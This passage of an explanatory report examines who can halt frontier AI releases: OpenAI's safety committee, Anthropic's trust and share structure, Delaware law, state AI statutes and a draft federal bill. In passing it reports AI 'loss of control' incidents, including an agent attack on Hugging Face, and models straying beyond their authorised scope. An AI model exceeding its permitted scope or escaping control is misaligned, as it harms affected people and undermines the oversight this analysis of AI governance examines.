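Three of the five would then sit on both boards. The memorandum sets no voting rule for the committee. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano could not halt a model without the support of at least one PBC director.

Christiano's appointment appears to have met the deadline of 28 October 2026. Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's wording differs slightly, referring to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair. Christiano would not count if "current" meant already in office in October 2025, but that reading seems strained, and even the critics at Not For Private Gain treated a new appointment as a way to comply. Neither attorney general appears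 to have publicly confirmed that OpenAI met the condition.

### What the committee did in 2026

OpenAI slowed or withheld models several times in 2026. Its board's safety committee had the power to require most of these steps, but it is unclear whether the committee required any of them.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model for more safety testing, then released it in stages from 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access first, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber capabilities. A safety committee might well ask for this kind of restricted launch, but OpenAI presented it as the company's decision.

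The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to one report, InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch article. If so, the committee must have approved Astra's release or at least allowed it. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

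The Insider reported that OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns among the company's researchers. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. Neither article on the delay mentions the SSC.

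The committee's members may still have privately pressed for a delay, or managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to object. The public sees only the company's decision, as with the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's most recent description of the committee gives it a weaker role than the memorandum does. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations may be "overseen by" the SSC. Overseeing a decision doesn't necessarily include the right to approve it, which the committee is supposed to have under term 9. OpenAI may have been summarising loosely.

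### The attorneys general and their critics

Jennings described the result as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and her office called the committee a "critical decision maker". But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overstates the history, since the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. However, Altman returned within days, which somewhat supports Weissman's broader point.

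Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal and called the committee's approval right the most important change. But it doubted that the committee would use the right effectively, because part-time directors cannot realistically supervise thousands of employees developing a fast-moving frontier technology. It wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, and it asked the attorneys general to require that each important safety decision be recorded in writing when it is made. It is unclear whether either has happened.

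The group also worried about the Foundation's financial stake, which was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. The Foundation will receive more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the Foundation, and therefore its committee, a reason to prefer speed. Term 8 removes only part of this problem, because the Foundation spends its wealth on charity and a director could persuade herself that a higher share price serves the mission.

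One of the group's requests was for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description well. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the steps a developer can take. A member with these views is more likely than most directors to vote for a halt. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far produced very little of either that outsiders can check.

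Bonta's view of OpenAI has hardened. When California sued the company in November 2026, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported, and he blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the committee either did not hear about many of the incidents or heard and could not prevent more, and the lawsuit may reveal which.

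## What power do Anthropic's outside trustees have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove most of the company's directors, but its trustees cannot block a model's release directly. If they oppose a launch, they have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them. OpenAI's safety committee could, on paper, order a halt the same day. Anthropic's trustees are more removed from the business than that committee, however, and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

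Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its power over the board, but the company's seven co-founders now control most other shareholder votes.

### How the trust works

Anthropic presented the trust in 2023 as a remedy for a weakness in its status as a public benefit corporation. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so the directors have little incentive to put the public first. Anthropic created the trust to hold a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, and to reach a majority of the board within four years.

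The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company balances this aim and the interests of people it affects with stockholders' financial interests, so their formal mandate is not purely about safety.

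Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative at the time, has chaired the trust from the start. Later appointees include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October.

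Anthropic's trustees choose their fellow trustees, so the company's managers cannot fill the trust with friends through ordinary appointments. This also leaves outsiders with no ordinary way to replace trustees who do nothing.

Class T also entitles the trustees to notice of steps that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter (loops, 2026), gives two examples from the version amended in September 2026: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene. Neither example covers an ordinary product launch, and for launches the trustees depend mainly on what Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to tell them.

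Anthropic's trustees can advise the company's leaders and choose the people who supervise those leaders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus for investors denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic never expected them to rule on individual launches.

### What the stock-market listing changed

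Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, according to Negi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table*. It now has five classes of common stock, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* set out one by one:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
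| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The most important addition is the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new Class A shares the company sells. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had no extra voting power before the listing.

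The seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, each have one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Four founders who agree can therefore decide most questions that Anthropic puts to its shareholders.

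The trust still fills most of the board's seats, and the founders' vote normally decides the rest. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, the class that venture investors usually buy, filled one of those remaining seats. Outside investors now cannot fill any seat against the founders' wishes.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. That status exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

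The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors and might then be the most powerful body in the company, but the founders could hold their majority for many years before that.

### How stockholders can override the trustees

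Anthropic wanted to be able to undo the trust if the experiment failed, so it gave stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described three ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent.

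The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Until November 2025, one version of this route required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Another version required majorities of the founders' and preferred shares.

If the eligible stockholders had 1,000 votes between them, the 75% rule would have let holders of 750 votes take away the trust's right to choose directors, even if all five trustees objected. Any group with 251 votes could have blocked the change.

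The same threshold in the general vote after the listing would be 750 of the 1,000 votes. Founder LLC has 501. Each founder's own shares carry another 1.6% of the total, according to Financial Express, which adds about 112 votes and brings the founders to 613. They would need 137 of the remaining 387 votes, or a little over a third. Without the founders, those 387 votes would fall far short of the threshold.

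This calculation is only an illustration, because the threshold was due to rise after 2025 and the final prospectus gives Class T its own conditions for amendment. But it fits *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A safety researcher at Anthropic may therefore have a vote on overruling the trustees, though employees don't vote on model releases.

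The founders now seem better placed than the investors to terminate the trust, though critics used to worry mainly about investors. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The founders' power protects the trustees if shareholders want faster profits and the founders side with the trust. It protects them much less in a dispute with the founders, who include the chief executive, whose decisions the trustees would be most likely to question.

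### Is the trust weak, or only opaque?

Outsiders cannot easily judge the trust's strength because Anthropic kept the trust's most important terms private for years. On 22 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The analyst loops found no clause in the September charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. The way to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

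A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, could matter just as much. The charter implies that the trust is a party to it, and loops pointed out that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

The *Journal* also wrote that the trust can block important company decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account described only the trust's rights to choose directors and to receive notice. The newspaper may have meant that the trustees can block decisions through the board, or it may have known of a provision that Anthropic had not announced.

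Anthropic mainly defends the trust as an experiment. It argued in 2023 that designers rarely get such a structure right the first time, so stockholders need a "failsafe", and that the rising thresholds make the failsafe harder to use as the stakes grow. It also wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that stockholders can change the trust, but a poor one to the complaint about secrecy, since Anthropic could have published the terms of the experiment while running it.

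### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust has filled four seats on a board of seven:

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Software executive | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | Early 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
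| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

Anthropic did not say at the time that the trust had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred it because other shareholders had filled all the other seats. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. In a forum post reviewing the trust's record, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" when asking whether it elects a majority as promised.

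That majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. This left six directors: three chosen by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote against the trust's three directors with the support of his sister and Razavi. The trustees could have prevented this by replacing Kreps, and it is unclear why they waited at least four months.

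None of the four directors is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's conclusion that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. But the appointments don't show that the trustees ignore AI's risks. Anthropic pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He has spent years in a business that requires evidence of safety before a product can be sold, and Anthropic's other directors may have little experience of that.

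He and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, so the trust had chosen both. It is unclear whether this committee can hold back a model, as OpenAI's can.

The trustees' financial independence doesn't extend to the directors they appoint. Hastings holds 9,410 shares as stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Hastings would not personally keep the fund's profits, and the stock awards are small for a man of his wealth. But when Anthropic explained in 2023 why it needed a trust, it listed payment in shares among the things that align directors with stockholders.

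If the trustees thought an imminent launch was reckless, they could advise Dario Amodei against it, but they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted. The directors they appoint could take the matter to the board and, if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed, order a delay or replace him. If those directors thought the launch was safe, the trustees would have to remove them and find others willing to serve. By then the model might already be on sale, and the founders might have begun gathering votes to change the trust. The threat of removal may make directors listen to the trustees earlier, but the trust does not appear to have removed anyone.

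### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the trustees a place in individual decisions, though a minor one. The 2025 version worked roughly like this:

1. Staff tested a model and reported on its capabilities and on the safeguards around it.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the model had crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient.
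3. If they decided to go ahead, they shared the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before doing so.

Neither the board nor the trust had to approve the decision. The trustees had a right to information, but they could act on it only before the launch.

The officer is part of management. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. If he still holds it, he is unusually secure in the role because he is one of the seven people who direct the Class F vote. He also keeps about 239 million shares, including options and stock awards, after the listing. Those shares are worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, before the cost of exercising the options, so a delay that hurt the share price could cost him more than almost anyone else at the company.

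The current policy probably keeps the outline of this chain, although Risk Reports now pass along it. If a report seems too optimistic, the trustees can request an outside review, so they no longer have to rely on either management or their own technical knowledge. A bad review would not stop the model, but it would give the trust's directors a reason to act. Anthropic has also committed to embedding evaluators in the company.

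### The abandoned commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the policy's history, compares it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The promise to pause was meant to hold when commercial pressure made stopping most painful.

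If a model reached the next risk level before Anthropic had finished its defences against theft of the model's weights, the original policy required the company to pause until it had finished them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 allows the company to continue if it explains in a Risk Report why it considers the remaining danger acceptable.

The company can still choose to pause. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders. But Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic will not slow its progress at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. A pause would also cost far more than it would have in 2023, because the company expected to be valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

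The rewrite weakened the trustees' position, as it did any other objector's. It is hard for five part-time outsiders to dispute management's judgement about costs and benefits, even with a reviewer's help.

The 2025 policy required the board to consult the trustees when approving amendments, but the trustees had no power to block the rewrite. Anthropic does not appear to have published their advice. Their directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board either, because the rewrite took effect seven weeks before those directors became a majority. Anthropic's later revisions did not restore the commitment to pause.

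## Which of these powers can be enforced, and by whom?

A safety researcher who objects to a release can seldom enforce these powers in court herself. Shareholders can enforce some of them, and the other party to a contract others. Only public officials can enforce a published safety framework.

### Why a staff committee can only advise

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter says otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state.

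Section 141(c) lets the board delegate its powers only to a committee of directors, which can then make binding decisions in the board's name. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) holds only the authority that management gives it, and management's authority comes from the board. Even if an OpenAI policy promised the SAG a veto and executives respected it for years, the board could cancel it at any meeting.

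By default, the section also makes more than half of a committee's members a quorum and lets a majority of those present decide. Section 141(j) extends these rules to nonprofits without shareholders, so they probably apply to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation. Unless the Foundation's own rules require more votes, two members could order a halt if the SSC has five members and only three attend. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who do not sit on the board of OpenAI's business, could then outvote a colleague who does.

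A company could give its safety staff a lasting veto by writing it into the charter. Section 141(a) allows a charter to transfer some of the board's powers, and the accompanying duties, to other people. Staff with such a veto might therefore owe shareholders the same duties as directors and face the same lawsuits, which could make the job hard to fill. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have tried this.

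A charter is much harder to change than a policy. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, generally requires the directors to adopt a resolution and then a majority of the voting shares to approve it. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. Anthropic's trust holds the only Class T share, so it gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would weaken that share's rights. However, the trust's own amendment rules may give stockholders another way to bypass the trustees. Anthropic needed no shareholder vote to drop its commitment to pause, because that commitment was only in a policy.

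A company has good reason to keep technical rules out of its charter, because a test that is informative this year may be useless next year. That reason doesn't apply to rules about who decides, so the company could put those in its charter and leave the tests to a policy.

### Contracts that restrict a board

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so section 141(c) gives it no direct power over OpenAI Group PBC. Its approval right comes from a contract, and until recently it was doubtful whether Delaware courts would enforce such contracts.

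The doubt came from a lawsuit over an agreement in which Moelis & Company, an investment bank, promised its founder a say in many of the board's decisions. A shareholder challenged the agreement nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, held several of the agreement's provisions unenforceable because they took too much authority from the board and were not in the charter. The court also found that a separate provision violated section 141(c), according to McCarter & English's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*.

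Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter. A company may now promise a current or future shareholder by contract not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". A court won't enforce such a promise if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026, but only because the shareholder had sued too late. It did not decide whether the founder's rights were consistent with section 141(a) (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*, 2026). The court asked whether the company could have adopted the same provisions by any lawful means (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, 2026). Because the company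 could have put them in its charter, the provisions were at most "voidable", which means that a challenger has to sue in time, here within three years. The Court of Chancery has since examined the ruling's wider effects in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's deep doctrinal dive into the definition of voidable v. void* (2026).

Section 122(18) appears to cover the SSC's approval right, because the Foundation is a shareholder and OpenAI restructured after the section took effect in August 2024. If the business launched a model against the committee's order, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract and might get an injunction. But the Foundation's board would have to authorise the suit, and in November 2025 almost all its members also sat on the business's board. An employee is not a party to the contract and probably couldn't enforce it.

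Section 122(18) might also give safety staff a stronger position than any of them now has. Anthropic could, for instance, promise its trust not to launch a model above a certain risk level without a staff committee's consent. The section's wording doesn't seem to limit whose consent a contract may require. The trustees could enforce the promise in court, though they could also agree to drop it.

### Who can sue over a public benefit

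Delaware law largely prevents the public from bringing a claim based on a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance profit with the public benefit, but this obligation gives them no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

Directors also meet their duty to shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's directors read a tester's warning about a biological risk, question her and her managers, and approve the launch. A court would almost certainly leave the decision alone. It would do the same if they held the model back, which supports the forum commenter's view that Anthropic's board could safely refuse a launch even at a high cost. Even a director with a fortune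 in company shares usually counts as disinterested, because share ownership alone doesn't create a conflict.

Few people can bring the case. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $852 billion in May 2026, so 2% would have been worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. Anthropic's listing has therefore made it much easier to qualify to sue, and a group of long-serving employees could plausibly own enough shares between them. They would still have to overcome the directors' protection under section 365.

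State attorneys general have the main responsibility for enforcing the OpenAI Foundation's charitable mission. A charity's directors can usually also sue over its mission, but members of the public usually can't. Donors may have a claim if they attached conditions to a gift, though this can be hard to prove.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over its mission in 2024. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breach of charitable trust and asked the court to remove Altman. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The deadline was three years, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.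 The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and Musk said he would appeal.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got further without a trial. They obtained conditions on safety and control in exchange for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring, as Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarised. They had leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them, and companies rarely want anything from them when about to release a model.

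### Does a written objection put directors at risk?

Directors of Delaware corporations also have a duty of oversight. It began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company accused of illegal payments to doctors. In approving a settlement, the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. Under later decisions, directors are also liable if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

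In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell had no such system for food safety. Managers had received tests showing listeria in the company's plants, but no board committee oversaw food safety and no procedure required managers to tell the directors. Three people died in an outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed, partly because food safety was essential to a company whose only product was ice cream.

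In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, at least within their own areas. It let shareholders pursue a claim that the former head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment. But it dismissed the claim against the directors because they had learned of the problem and responded.

By analogy, model safety is essential to a company that sells frontier AI. If a researcher sends the board a written objection before a launch, the directors can't later claim that nobody warned them. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees and officers, so a favourable SAG recommendation would normally shield them. Her objection may weaken that protection, because it is harder to rely on the recommendation in good faith when a detailed rebuttal is attached.

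Her objection matters more if it reaches the board. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect certain company records before they sue, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited this right to formal documents, such as board minutes and materials given to directors. An inspection would probably not turn up an email to her manager.

Even so, directors face only a modest threat. They are liable only for bad faith, so they can protect themselves by discussing the objection, asking management to reply and recording their reasons. This gives the researcher a hearing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to agree with her.

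The duty of oversight is also mainly about breaking the law. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to recognise a business risk. A court could treat an objection that a model is "too dangerous" as a warning of business risk, which might not support an oversight claim. A complaint that the directors struck the wrong balance between profit and the public might not support one either, because under section 365(c) striking the wrong balance is not bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. If the company skipped a test its published framework requires, an objector would do better to say so in writing. California law now obliges large developers to follow their frameworks, so that would be a warning of illegality.

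Finally, shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf after the harm has occurred, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to anyone the model injured. The risk of a suit might also lead a company's lawyers to discourage employees from putting objections in writing, which would leave directors less informed. A written objection therefore gives directors a reason to investigate a possible breach, but little reason to refuse a lawful launch.

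### Laws that make a framework binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of the developers' voluntary promises legally binding. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and which governance practices ensure that staff carry out the rules.

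The law doesn't require a safety committee, a staff vote or a board veto. A company could leave every release decision to its chief executive if its framework described this honestly. But if it promises a review and then skips it, California's attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A false or misleading statement about compliance can also lead to a penalty, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also sets a 15-day deadline for reporting security incidents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted before the bill became law.

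OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53. The Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires, but the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to Appendix B of that document, which contains the SAG's procedure, for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The SAG's recommendations also inform, "as available and appropriate", the written justification that OpenAI must produce when it accepts a model's risks. The attorney general would have a fairly clear case if OpenAI launched a model without any written justification, but leadership could read the SAG's advice and reject it without a breach, because the advice was never binding.

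The SAG, the general counsel and executives, among others, can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight", which may not mean approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a weaker rule could be in effect before outsiders learn of it. California requires this kind of disclosure but leaves the company free to make the change.

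New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An investigation may deter them more because it can expose internal records.

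The European Union is more specific about governance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles:

- Oversight, for example by a board committee or a suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks, for example by the head of research.
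- Support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer who does not also run model development.
- Assurance, for example by the head of internal audit.

Separating the third role from development gives at least one senior person fewer reasons to favour a launch. The Code also expects companies to let staff challenge decisions about these risks, but gives them no vote. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who have the oversight role, probably depend on the parent company for their seats, so they may find it hard to oppose a launch it wants.

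The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No penalty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act has a comparable effect.

But prosecutors don't need an AI law to seek such an order. California's November suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group rests on claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It is unclear whether the attorney general also relies on SB 53. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and he accuses the company of answering with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

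Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to young users of ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that the states also asked the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. No court has ruled on the claims. Such an order would restrict development more than any penalty under SB 53 could.

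### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could take much of this enforcement away from the states (preemption). In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers would still have to adopt safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers, but would report serious incidents to the US Commerce Department.

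The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending" under the draft.

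He also found a clause that listed the power to halt a dangerous model, including by court order, among the powers states would lose. The leaked text did not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would have kept the power. If Congress completed the clause as he thought Anthropic intended, California could not obtain a statutory court order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He proposed letting state attorneys general petition the same federal court.

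Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a reply, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that any override should be narrow and that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. He said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power. He also noted that the draft would extend federal power by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

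Mowshowitz agreed that this last point was a big improvement. But he argued that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He added that the attack on Hugging Face would not have reached the draft's thresholds for damage or deaths. Cimino had conceded that the thresholds, which came from California law, probably needed to be reconsidered.

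Anthropic has a plausible reason to fear a strong federal power. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that US export controls forced it to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Wiblin also understood why Anthropic might not want to give a hostile administration more discretion. This concern is a good reason to involve a judge but a weak reason to remove the states' authority, since states could act if the administration refused to. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted that Anthropic had itself argued in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

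The main alternatives to Anthropic's draft are the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in the summer, and a bill drafted by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable". He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on officials' power to write detailed rules, but better on auditors' access to information. None of the three appears to have become law by mid-November 2026, so the states keep their powers for now.

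### Sources of authority compared

| Mechanism | Source of its authority | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff committee's advice | Company policy | Management or the board | Management or the board; the attorney general, if a legally required framework promises the review |
| Ordinary board committee | Board resolution or bylaws, under section 141(c) | Usually the full board | The board; shareholders, if directors breach their duties |
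| SSC's approval right at OpenAI | Contract with OpenAI Group; conditions agreed with the attorneys general | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, within those conditions | The Foundation; the attorneys general, for their conditions |
| Anthropic's trust | Charter and trust agreement | Directors and shareholders, with a Class T vote; possibly a supermajority of stockholders alone | The trustees |
| PBC balancing duty | Delaware statute and the charter | Delaware's legislature; directors and shareholders, for the charter | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million in shares if listed and less than 2% |
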